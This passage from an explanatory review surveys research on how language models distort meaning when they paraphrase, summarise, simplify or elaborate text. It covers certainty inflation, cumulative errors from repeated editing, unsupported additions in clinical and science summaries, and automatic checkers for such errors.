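Most of the changes were slight. If we count only pairs where the judge called one version *clearly* more certain, the rate for news rewrites falls to 4.3–15.6%. An older classifier, which scores each sentence separately, found changes in 25–36% of the paraphrased findings and 6–13% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences. It matched the annotators less well than the judge did, but it also found that certainty rose more often than it fell in the paraphrased findings for four of the five models. The evidence is therefore stronger for a tendency to raise certainty than for any particular rate.

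Larger models did not reliably do better. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. On paraphrased X-ray sentences, the two models' rates were nearly the same, at 27.4% for Opus and 29.1% for Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano on news.

In a smaller extension to whole documents, the five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts, and increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. In X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. Most sentences in a full report contain no hedge to remove, which probably explains part of the difference from the sentence-level results. Belem and colleagues regard the document figures as preliminary because they have not checked the judge's ratings of whole documents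 against those of human annotators.

It is still unclear why models change the certainty of claims when they paraphrase. The researchers asked the models about each scientific claim to test whether they strengthen claims they "believe" and weaken those they "doubt", but the answers had almost no correlation with the changes. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or training on human ratings may favour answers that sound decisive, but the study did not test either explanation.

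### Instructions and decoding

One remedy is to ask the model to keep the author's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to the prompts for the scientific findings, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged across the five models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made rises and falls in certainty about equally common, but this balance does not help a reader who receives an overconfident sentence. About four in ten rewrites still changed the certainty of the source.

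Making the output less random increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly through more rises in certainty. A model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The increase occurred at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable word (*greedy decoding*). This may remove hedges that are less probable than a plain statement. For example, if a model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "may be" a probability of 40%, random choice keeps the hedge in four rewrites out of ten, while greedy decoding never does.

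Instructions have also proved insufficient for clinical notes, where the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can determine whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 medical findings, each with words that express its certainty. They graded that certainty on five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and only something to check. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Without an instruction about uncertainty, the models preserved the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five findings into definite statements. Telling them to keep hedged statements hedged did not fully prevent these changes.

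These rates are much higher than the 2% to 5% for whole X-ray reports, largely because Du and colleagues count only findings with a marked level of certainty, while Belem and colleagues count every sentence. Du and colleagues also extracted the findings with a rule-based program, and two reviewers judged its output correct only 82% of the time on average, so some of the apparent changes may be extraction errors. None of the five levels covers findings that the source states as definitely present, so the benchmark can't measure how often models weaken such findings. Its results alone therefore can't prove that models favour certainty.

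According to Kaliutau, *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that model summaries and rewrites can change the level of certainty expressed in clinical, legal and scientific text.

### Meaning in edited essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined how LLM revision affects whole arguments, not just how certain they sound. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

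One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude was supposed to correct the grammar, but it reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and still concluded that America is not ready. In the same sentence, it dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

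It is less clear how often this happens, because most of the study's measurements don't test whether a claim changed. To measure vocabulary, Abdulhai and colleagues compared how often each word occurs before and after editing. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude changed the essays least of the three models, but its general revisions still averaged 0.476. Many of GPT-5 mini's general revisions scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. They rewrote far more than the students did, but a faithful paraphrase in completely new words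 would also have a high divergence.

The researchers measured meaning mainly by comparing embeddings. The models' edits moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' edits did, and mostly in the same direction. This is good evidence that the essays became more alike, but weaker evidence that their meaning changed, because embeddings also reflect style and can fail to capture a single decisive word. In the study by Belem and colleagues, the rewrites had embeddings very similar to those of their sources, even though many had changed in certainty.

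The expert comments also complicate the comparison. Some of them concerned claims and evidence, so a model that was also told to edit only the grammar received conflicting instructions. The students had the same comments but knew what they had meant to say, which a model can only infer from the draft.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. Heavy users may have had weaker opinions from the start, so the model may not have caused the whole difference.

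### Repeated rewriting

An email or report may go through several rewrites, each starting from the previous version. The data processing inequality applies to the whole chain, so if one version loses a hedge, it can be restored later only by guessing. The inequality doesn't show how quickly information is lost, so researchers have measured this by experiment.

Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five passes in total. For scientific findings, most changes in certainty happened in the first pass, and the rates then stayed almost level. For X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating, while decreases stayed nearly constant for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one pass and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present"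 and then "are present", which reports as fact what the radiologist had only considered possible.

A simple model helps to explain the two patterns. Suppose each pass strengthens an unchanged sentence with probability u and returns a strengthened one to its original certainty with probability d. After k passes, the share of strengthened sentences is

s_k = u / (u + d) × [1 − (1 − u − d)^k]

If no sentences revert, d is zero and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − u)^k. With Claude's first-pass rate of 20%, this gives 67% after five passes, compared with the observed 40%. Reversals would explain the gap only if about 28% of the strengthened sentences reverted in every pass, but Belem and colleagues found that they rarely did. A better explanation is that some sentences change more easily than others. The easiest ones change in the first pass, and only about 7% of the remaining sentences change in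 each later pass.

For scientific findings, the formula gives a level line after the first pass only if u and d add up to 1. Sentences would then have to switch back and forth constantly, which they also rarely did. More likely, the first paraphrase puts the finding into wording the model already tends to produce, so later passes tend to leave it unchanged. The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 for the findings. A model therefore has more chances to strengthen the X-ray claims little by little, although the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

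Belem and colleagues contrast their results with two studies from 2025. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues tracked toxicity, sentiment and length through chains of paraphrases and freer rewriting. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed and colleagues tracked facts and meaning through chains of translations. In both studies, a lower temperature reduced distortion when the task required the model to stay close to the source's content. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty, so a setting that protects the facts in a text may still make its claims sound more certain.

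Repeated editing can do much more damage when each edit is a different task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and fiction. Every task came with a second instruction that reversed it. For example, a model had to split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files back into date order, which should recover the original ledger. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program written for the document's field compared the result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

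The table shows how much of the original remained. The third column assumes that every round trip does the same proportional damage as the first. The last two columns cover round trips that lost at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
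| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 14% | 35.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% over 20 edits. Most of this came from a few round trips that went badly wrong, while others left the document almost intact. A user who finds no problem in the first few edits therefore has little assurance about the next ones. Comparing models on early scores can also be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but Kimi finished at 64.1% and GPT-5 at 48.3%.

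Damage continued to accumulate with further edits, but more slowly. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, even though the tasks had begun to repeat. Damage was also greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it without removing it, which is probably harder for a reader to notice.

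All four models tested did worse when given basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code, even though such tools let an agent change one line of a file without regenerating the rest. GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits was 71.5% without tools and 68.3% with them. Laban and colleagues did not optimise this set-up and chose tasks that a short program could not solve, so a better agent might do well where theirs failed. Newer models may also be more reliable, since GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7%.

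Errors therefore compound when later rewrites still have something to change, such as another hedge in an X-ray sentence or a part of the ledger that the model reorganises in the next task. They level off when the wording has stopped changing or the vulnerable passages have already been altered. A user who needs several versions of a text can make each one from the original to avoid a chain of rewrites, and one who needs a series of edits can compare the final document with the original instead of the previous version.

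### Whether a change in certainty is an error

The direction of the change matters, as with "may take" and "will take" in the bridge notice. A rewrite that drops a hedge makes a claim the source doesn't support, while one that adds a hedge only says less than the source. Certainty distortion combines the two, so the separate rates for increases in certainty measure faithfulness better than the totals.

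Researchers classify these changes differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) checks summaries of financial texts with a judge whose prompt lists the loss of a hedge as a type of hallucination, alongside wrong numbers and invented details. The subtitle of *Epistemic Erosion* describes an error class "beyond hallucination", and Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from factuality. A reported hallucination rate therefore may or may not include lost hedges.

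Kaliutau suggests testing a rewrite by looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. One finding in the study by Belem and colleagues was that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, which Gemini changed to "is". The source allows for a second child bringing more happiness, but the rewrite doesn't, so this is an error. Where another source had "We show" that a single meal had a lasting effect, Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it. Both versions rule out a meal without a lasting effect, so the rewrite makes almost the same claim about the meal, although it exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

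The judge also flagged at least one pair that passes this test. A radiologist had written that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude"; in the rewrite, it was difficult to determine whether there was any. Both sentences leave the question open, yet the judge scored the rewrite as clearly more certain.

The low agreement between annotators is a good reason to distrust individual verdicts about slight changes, but people agreed more on clear ones. When three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs with controlled changes, agreement was high (a kappa of about 0.74) for findings that had been deliberately strengthened or weakened, and low (0.22) for those meant to be equal. A study that counts errors could therefore include only clearly strengthened findings and have people check them.

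Slight changes can still reveal a tendency across many texts, because random disagreement should produce about as many rises as falls. The judge's errors leaned slightly upward, with 9 false rises and 4 false falls per 100 unchanged pairs, a gap of 5 percentage points. For Claude Haiku's news rewrites, the gap was about 24 points, far too large for this bias to explain.

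## Experiments on elaboration and simplification

An elaboration is supposed to add information, unlike a paraphrase, where any added claim is an error. To evaluate an elaboration, researchers have to decide whether the addition explains the text, fits the context and is true. Early experiments concentrated on explanation and fit. More recently, researchers have tried to check truth automatically, with limited success on model-written text.

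### Generating an explanation

Srikanth and Li tested whether a model could replace the explanations that professional editors had added to news articles for children. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it further on the simplified articles. In the version they had people evaluate, GPT-2 wrote each explanation from the four sentences before it.

Srikanth and Li found that GPT-2 learned to use the editors' short sentences and simple vocabulary, but that its additions often did not fit the article. In one story, a panther leaves a cage and runs into a forest, and the editor explained that wildlife workers were setting it free. One of GPT-2's versions was "The news of the escape made people angry." The article is about a planned release, though an escape is a reasonable guess from the four sentences of context. Another version, "The news was not good", does not explain the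 event.

Two expert evaluators looked at three outputs for each of 116 passages and selected any that were coherent, on topic, plausible and similar to an explanation. They selected 53.2% of the outputs in which GPT-2 always chose the most probable word and 44.9% of those generated with some randomness. They selected 58.0% of the outputs when the researchers generated several random versions and kept one that depended on its context about as much as the editor's explanation did. This last method requires knowing what kind of explanation the editor wrote, so it shows what better selection could achieve but can't be used in practice.

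Wu and colleagues gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 up to five sentences of context, followed by nothing, by the generic prompt "Please explain the last sentence in simple terms", or by a specific question to answer. They based the specific questions on their account of elaborations as answers to implicit questions. Two linguistics students, who did not see the questions, then ranked the best two of seven candidates for each of 50 passages. One candidate was the editor's own explanation.

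| What followed the context | Ranked first as an explanation | Ranked first for coherence |
|---|---|---|
| A question written by an annotator | 19% | 21% |
| A question from a model that had seen the editor's explanation | 16% | 22% |
| A question from a model that was given the phrase to explain | 19% | 9% |
| A question from a model that chose the phrase itself | 10% | 8% |
| Nothing | 8% | 10% |

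The editors' explanations ranked first as explanations 27% of the time and first for coherence 28% of the time. The generic prompt did worst, with 2% of first places for coherence and 3% of second places on each measure. With seven candidates, random ranking would put each one in any given place about 14% of the time. The sample is small, so the difference between 19% and 16% means little, but the gap between the annotators' questions and no question is more convincing.

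An example from Wu and colleagues suggests why a specific question helped. An article about the writer Alice Munro mentions that she wrote about her life after "the social revolution of the 1960s". With no question, GPT-3 continued the story and invented a quotation from Munro about the state of the novel. With the generic prompt, it restated the sentence, because the prompt didn't identify what needed explaining. When asked what had happened during the social revolution, GPT-3 described "a time of great change and upheaval". The question specified which phrase to explain and what kind of information to give. GPT-3's answer was still vague, whereas the editor had explained that people began to break free of traditional roles.

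Part of the advantage came from the annotators who wrote the questions. They had seen the editor's explanation, although they were told to keep its content out of their questions. Evaluators considered 88% of the annotators' questions reasonable, but only 42% of those written by models that hadn't seen the explanation. One model asked who had caused the changes in Munro's community, and GPT-3 answered that this was not clear, which would be out of place in a news article.

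Current models are probably better at choosing what to explain, but a user who wants a particular term explained can still avoid the problem by naming it. Neither experiment tested whether the additions were true. Evaluators judged GPT-2's output only on whether it was plausible, and an invented quotation can be plausible.

### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

Simplification can change a text even when nobody asks for an explanation. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, divided the changes into three types and illustrated them with invented sentences:

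- **Insertion:** a sentence about a trip last week gains a destination, Alaska.
- **Deletion:** "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it."
- **Substitution:** a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each.

Crowdworkers compared original sentences with simplified versions written by people and by five systems. Some sentences came from news articles that professionals had rewritten for children, and the others came from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition. In the table, the first figure is the share of sentences with each type of change, and the figure in brackets is the share in which the change was serious enough to lose the main idea.

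| Text and writer | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, professional editors | 31.3% (11.1%) | 83.7% (42.9%) | 4.6% (0.8%) |
| News, T5 | 16.6% (7.0%) | 70.6% (26.9%) | 5.9% (0%) |
| News, Dress | 0% (0%) | 61.3% (32.1%) | 22.4% (15.9%) |
| Wikipedia, human writers | 6.6% (0.3%) | 21.5% (3.5%) | 7.6% (0.9%) |
| Wikipedia, T5 | 2.4% (0.8%) | 17.6% (3.2%) | 1.6% (0%) |
| Wikipedia, Access | 9.1% (0.9%) | 40.6% (5.7%) | 26.8% (8.2%) |
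| Wikipedia, ControlTS | 9.5% (1.7%) | 50.4% (11.3%) | 16.8% (1.7%) |

On news, the professional editors inserted information about twice as often as Google's T5, which made the most insertions of the systems tested on news. Most systems made more substitutions than the human writers whose work they were trained on. Devaraj and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the models, not from their training examples. All five systems predate ChatGPT, so the frequencies are mainly of historical interest.

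The figures for the editors also overstate how much they changed. The annotators saw one sentence at a time, while the editors rewrote whole articles and could move a fact from one sentence to the next. A moved fact would count as a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other, although the article still contained it.

Some insertions look like ordinary simplification. An editor replaced "a hotbed of dissent" with a place where protest marches are held, which is easier to read but makes a narrower claim. In a medical text, a system changed a finding of no difference in complication rates into a statement that there was not enough evidence to tell whether an important difference existed. This change could mislead a patient choosing between two operations.

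Similarity measures detect some types of change much better than others. BERTScore had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the severity of deletions, −0.40 with insertions and only −0.13 with substitutions. A substitution such as changing "100 cats" to "200 cats" barely affects how similar two sentences look. People also found substitutions hard to judge. On the human-written simplifications, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions.

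"Insertion" covers both a helpful definition and an invented fact. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates them by first asking whether an added fact is on topic. If it isn't, it counts as a *topic shift*, even if it is also false. A false fact that is on topic is a *faithfulness hallucination* if it contradicts the source, and otherwise a *factuality hallucination*:

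Error_factuality = (F_gen ∩ F_topic ∩ F_false) \ F_cont

Here F_gen is the set of facts in the output, F_topic is the set of facts that are on topic, F_false is the set of false facts, and F_cont is the set of facts that contradict the source. A correct definition of an artery is on topic and true, so it is not an error. But the scheme describes factuality hallucinations as facts that contradict general knowledge, so it doesn't cover some unsupported claims. For example, nothing supports the claim that flooding cracked the Mill Lane bridge, but the claim contradicts neither the council's notice nor general knowledge.

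### Clinical trials for three audiences

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers (such as insurers deciding which treatments to cover), producing 1,800 summaries. Each prompt contained seven fields from the trial's public record, including its results, and asked for 150 to 200 words using only that information.

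One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The average rating was by far the worst for unsupported claims, at 1.55. Numerical accuracy averaged 2.29, balanced reporting of good and bad results 2.71, and statistical claims 2.73. Ratings were broadly similar across the three models. Forbidding outside information therefore did not stop the models from adding claims, though a second annotator might have judged some of those claims more leniently.

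The ratings were also similar for the three audiences. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims, which Williams attributes to the extra paraphrasing and inference that plain language requires. This explanation is reasonable, but if the sample was evenly divided, there were only about 17 summaries per audience, so a small difference could easily be due to chance or to one annotator's habits.

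Williams then tried to make the summaries more faithful by adding ten related research abstracts to each prompt. A search program chose abstracts similar to the trial, giving extra weight to those that mentioned the same drugs or diseases. The models could use the abstracts as background but still had to keep to the trial record. Before and after this change, an entailment model compared every summary sentence with the record.

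The share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra sentence in every ten eight-sentence summaries. The improvement is statistically significant because the comparison covered 1,800 pairs of summaries, but few readers would notice it. No annotator rated the new summaries, and the automatic scores are a poor substitute. They gave no useful information about unsupported claims, the most serious problem, because their correlation with the annotator's ratings of those claims was −0.06.

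The entailment model also gave very low scores to nearly everything. The average was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. The scores were more likely low because the model compared each sentence with a whole trial record at once than because the records supported few of the sentences. Laban and colleagues had already found such comparisons unreliable.

### Why a correct definition scores badly

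Even a perfect entailment model would give low scores to good explanations. Suppose a trial record mentions a placebo without explaining the word, and a summary for patients adds that a placebo looks like the medicine but has no active ingredient. The definition is correct, but it doesn't follow from the record, so the model should classify it as "neither entailed nor contradicted" and give it a low probability of entailment.

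If six sentences of the summary score 0.95 and two correct definitions score 0.02, the average is

(6 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.02) / 8 = 0.72

Deleting the definitions would raise the score to 0.95 but make the summary harder to understand. A wrong definition, such as "a placebo is a small dose of the medicine", could also score 0.02. Lowering the pass mark would not help, because a mark low enough to accept the correct definition would also accept the wrong one. The checker needs evidence from outside the record to tell them apart.

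### Checking explanations against outside sources

You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, studied how much outside evidence such a check would need. They selected 200 plain-language summaries of medical research, written by the researchers who carried out the studies. Most came from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences classified 1,213 of the 2,740 sentences (44%) as explanations that add to the abstract. For about two-thirds of these, they found no matching sentence in the abstract. The sentences were hard to classify, and the kappa between annotators was only 0.43.

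| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 44% |
| Methods or results | 512 | 42% |
| Definition | 82 | 7% |
| Example | 10 | 1% |
| Other | 76 | 6% |

Definitions are only a small part of what the human writers added. Many of the other additions are details of the study's methods and results, which the writers knew from doing the research. A model given only the abstract has no source for these details unless the study was in its training data. Training a model to imitate these summaries from abstracts alone could therefore teach it to invent results, much as early summarisers learned to add facts when summarising BBC articles.

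PlainQAFact is a question-answering checker like QAGS, but it first uses a classifier to label each sentence as either simplifying something in the abstract or adding an explanation. For a simplified sentence, it looks for answers only in the abstract. For an explanation, it also uses passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

To test the method, You and Guo had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence to make it incorrect. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

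| Sentences checked | Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifications | Abstract | 94.8% |
| Explanations | Abstract | 72.7% |
| Explanations | Textbooks and StatPearls | 75.4% |
| Explanations | Abstract, textbooks and StatPearls | 81.0% |

PlainQAFact performs better with the abstract and the reference works together than with either alone. This makes sense if many explanations combine general medical knowledge with facts about the study. But even with all three sources, PlainQAFact is much less reliable on explanations than on simplifications.

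GPT-4o did better than PlainQAFact as a judge. On explanations that annotators had identified, its AUC was 88.7%, compared with 83.3% for PlainQAFact. However, GPT-4o had also generated the incorrect versions, so it may have detected traces of its own output. Its scores also varied much more from one run to the next.

PlainQAFact's AUC fell to 66.1% on FareBio, a collection of 175 plain-language summaries by seven language models, while the older checker QuestEval reached 86.4%. The labels are incomplete, and only 33 of the summaries that You and Guo built from FareBio counted as incorrect, so they partly blame the data. The uncertainty is large enough that PlainQAFact might be doing no better than guessing. Errors that GPT-4o introduces on purpose may also be easier to detect than errors that models make unprompted. The good results on human-written summaries are therefore weak evidence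 that the method would work on a model's explanations.

### The SimpleText competition

Researchers can compare detection methods at CLEF's *SimpleText*, a yearly competition in simplifying scientific text that includes a task on identifying and avoiding hallucination. The organisers introduced this task after finding many unrelated additions in earlier entries. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 36 entries in 2024 added whole sentences of spurious content for at least a tenth of the input sentences, and seven did so for at least half. One simplified abstract about enlarging digital images ended by claiming that the researchers' methods were designed to help people with mental health problems.

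For the 2025 competition, the organisers labelled a sentence *spurious* if more than 10% of its words had no match in the source. Two new words in a ten-word sentence are enough, so the label can apply to a correct definition or a faithful paraphrase as well as to an invented fact. About 90% of the test sentences were spurious. Without the source, the best systems were 91% accurate, hardly better than a program that labels every sentence spurious. With the source, the best system reached 98%, but the labels are based on word matches and don't establish whether the source supports a sentence.

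A second test used 2,659 simplified sentences that people had labelled by type of error. The labellers found no errors in 820. The best system had an F1 score of 0.76 for recognising these error-free sentences, but only 0.30 for detecting errors of information, which include topic shifts and both types of hallucination. Vendeville and colleagues suggest using software to remove the error-free sentences and having people examine a sample of the rest.

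The 2026 competition distinguishes "ungrounded injection", "grounded overgeneration", leaked instructions, repetition and failed output. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the best team identified the type of error, or its absence, with 82.7% accuracy. This score isn't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the categories are different.

Condrey's own entry in the simplification task used Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions not to add explanations or new information, and chose among several versions using a formula that favoured words from the source. It had the highest SARI score of all sentence-level entries. SARI compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in human simplifications. A system can therefore do well in this competition without explaining anything, even though explanations make up a large share of human-written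 plain-language summaries.

### Expanding notes into prose

Turning a few notes into an email or report gives a model more opportunity to add unsupported claims than simplifying a finished text does, because notes leave out causes, reasons and connections that full sentences usually contain. Williams's task was partly similar. The models had to turn separate fields of a trial record into continuous prose, and unsupported claims were the most serious problem there too.

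Rewriting in a more formal style can also lead to additions. Anschütz and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs at five levels of difficulty, and 16 readers assessed 75 of the results. The versions at the higher levels had the most added information, mainly embellishments and facts, while explanations and definitions were more common at the easiest level. Some additions lengthen the text without adding a claim. For example, the most difficult version of a paragraph about a Grammy-winning album by the band Greta Van Fleet adds that the album succeeded in "prevailing over its competitors", which follows from its having won.

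An invented example shows how the different kinds of addition can mix. A property manager writes this note:

> Boiler failed Tues night, Elm House. 14 flats no heating.
> Engineer coming Thurs. Portable heaters available from office.

A model might expand it into this message:

> On Tuesday night, the boiler at Elm House failed because of the cold weather, leaving 14 flats without heating. An engineer will come on Thursday to replace the pump. Until then, residents can collect portable heaters from the office between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. These heaters can set fire to curtains and bedding, so please keep them well away from both. We are sorry for the disruption, especially to the families with young children.

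| Claim | Support | Kind of addition |
|---|---|---|
| The boiler at Elm House failed on Tuesday night. | Note | None |
| Fourteen flats have no heating. | Note | None |
| Cold weather caused the failure. | Nothing | Cause |
| An engineer will come on Thursday. | Note | None |
| The engineer will replace the pump. | Nothing | Purpose |
| Residents can get portable heaters from the office. | Note | None |
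| They can collect them between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. | Nothing | Figures |
| Portable heaters can set fire to curtains and bedding. | World knowledge | Explanation |
| Families with young children live in the affected flats. | Nothing | Detail about people |

The note supports four of the nine claims, or 44%. Accepting world knowledge as support raises this to five, or 56%. Under the strict rule, deleting the fire warning would raise the score to four out of eight, or 50%, although the warning may be the most useful addition in the message.

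The four unsupported claims are all plausible guesses. Boilers do fail in cold weather, and there may well be young children in 14 flats. If the guesses are wrong, the reference to children might merely seem odd, but a resident who relied on the opening hours could spend a night without a heater.

The model guessed why the boiler failed, what the engineer will do and when the office is open, all of which the property manager probably knows. It would be safer to ask the model to write the message from the note alone and list any missing details separately for the manager to fill in. The model can still add the fire warning, which anyone can check.

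## Science summaries by models and by human writers compared

People also overstate results when they write about science. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage inflated about 30% of scientific findings. A model's error rate is therefore easier to judge alongside the rate for people doing the same job. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares summaries of the same articles by models and medical experts. It examines the scope of claims, meaning how many people or situations they cover, rather than how certain they sound.

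They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 articles all described clinical studies, and each also had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts report new research to doctors.

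### How a summary can broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes in scope, and the table gives an example of each. One of them produces a *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "75%".

| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limited result becomes generic | Over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling their blood sugar. (LLaMA 3.3) |
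| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" premature heartbeats. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Finding becomes recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. | Doctors and patients "should" consider the diet as a preferred approach. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

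The first summary leaves out the doses and the length of the trial, which a doctor would need to know. The last summary changes less, because the original already supported using the diet.

A text counted as *generalised* if at least one of its statements about results was generic, used the present tense or made a recommendation. Two researchers coded every text, and a third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report high agreement, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

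### Results for medical abstracts

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The next table shows the share of generalised summaries for three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
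| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Both ends of this range are differences, in percentage points, from the abstracts' own 20%. The lower end comes from DeepSeek's 46% with the plain prompt, and the upper end from LLaMA 3.3's 93% with the accuracy prompt.

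With the plain prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts that were not already generalised. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48, DeepSeek 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.

None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The recommendation is convincing for Claude 2 and fairly convincing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised twice as often as the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 had only one more generalised summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the paper lists it among the models that overgeneralised. Neither model's result meets the stricter significance threshold the researchers set to allow for multiple tests.

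The paper also concludes that newer models tend to be worse. The rates rose from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also used most of the newer models through the providers' websites, where hidden settings can affect the output.

### Odds ratios and the expert summaries

For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The *odds* of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. An *odds ratio* divides one set of odds by another:

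odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

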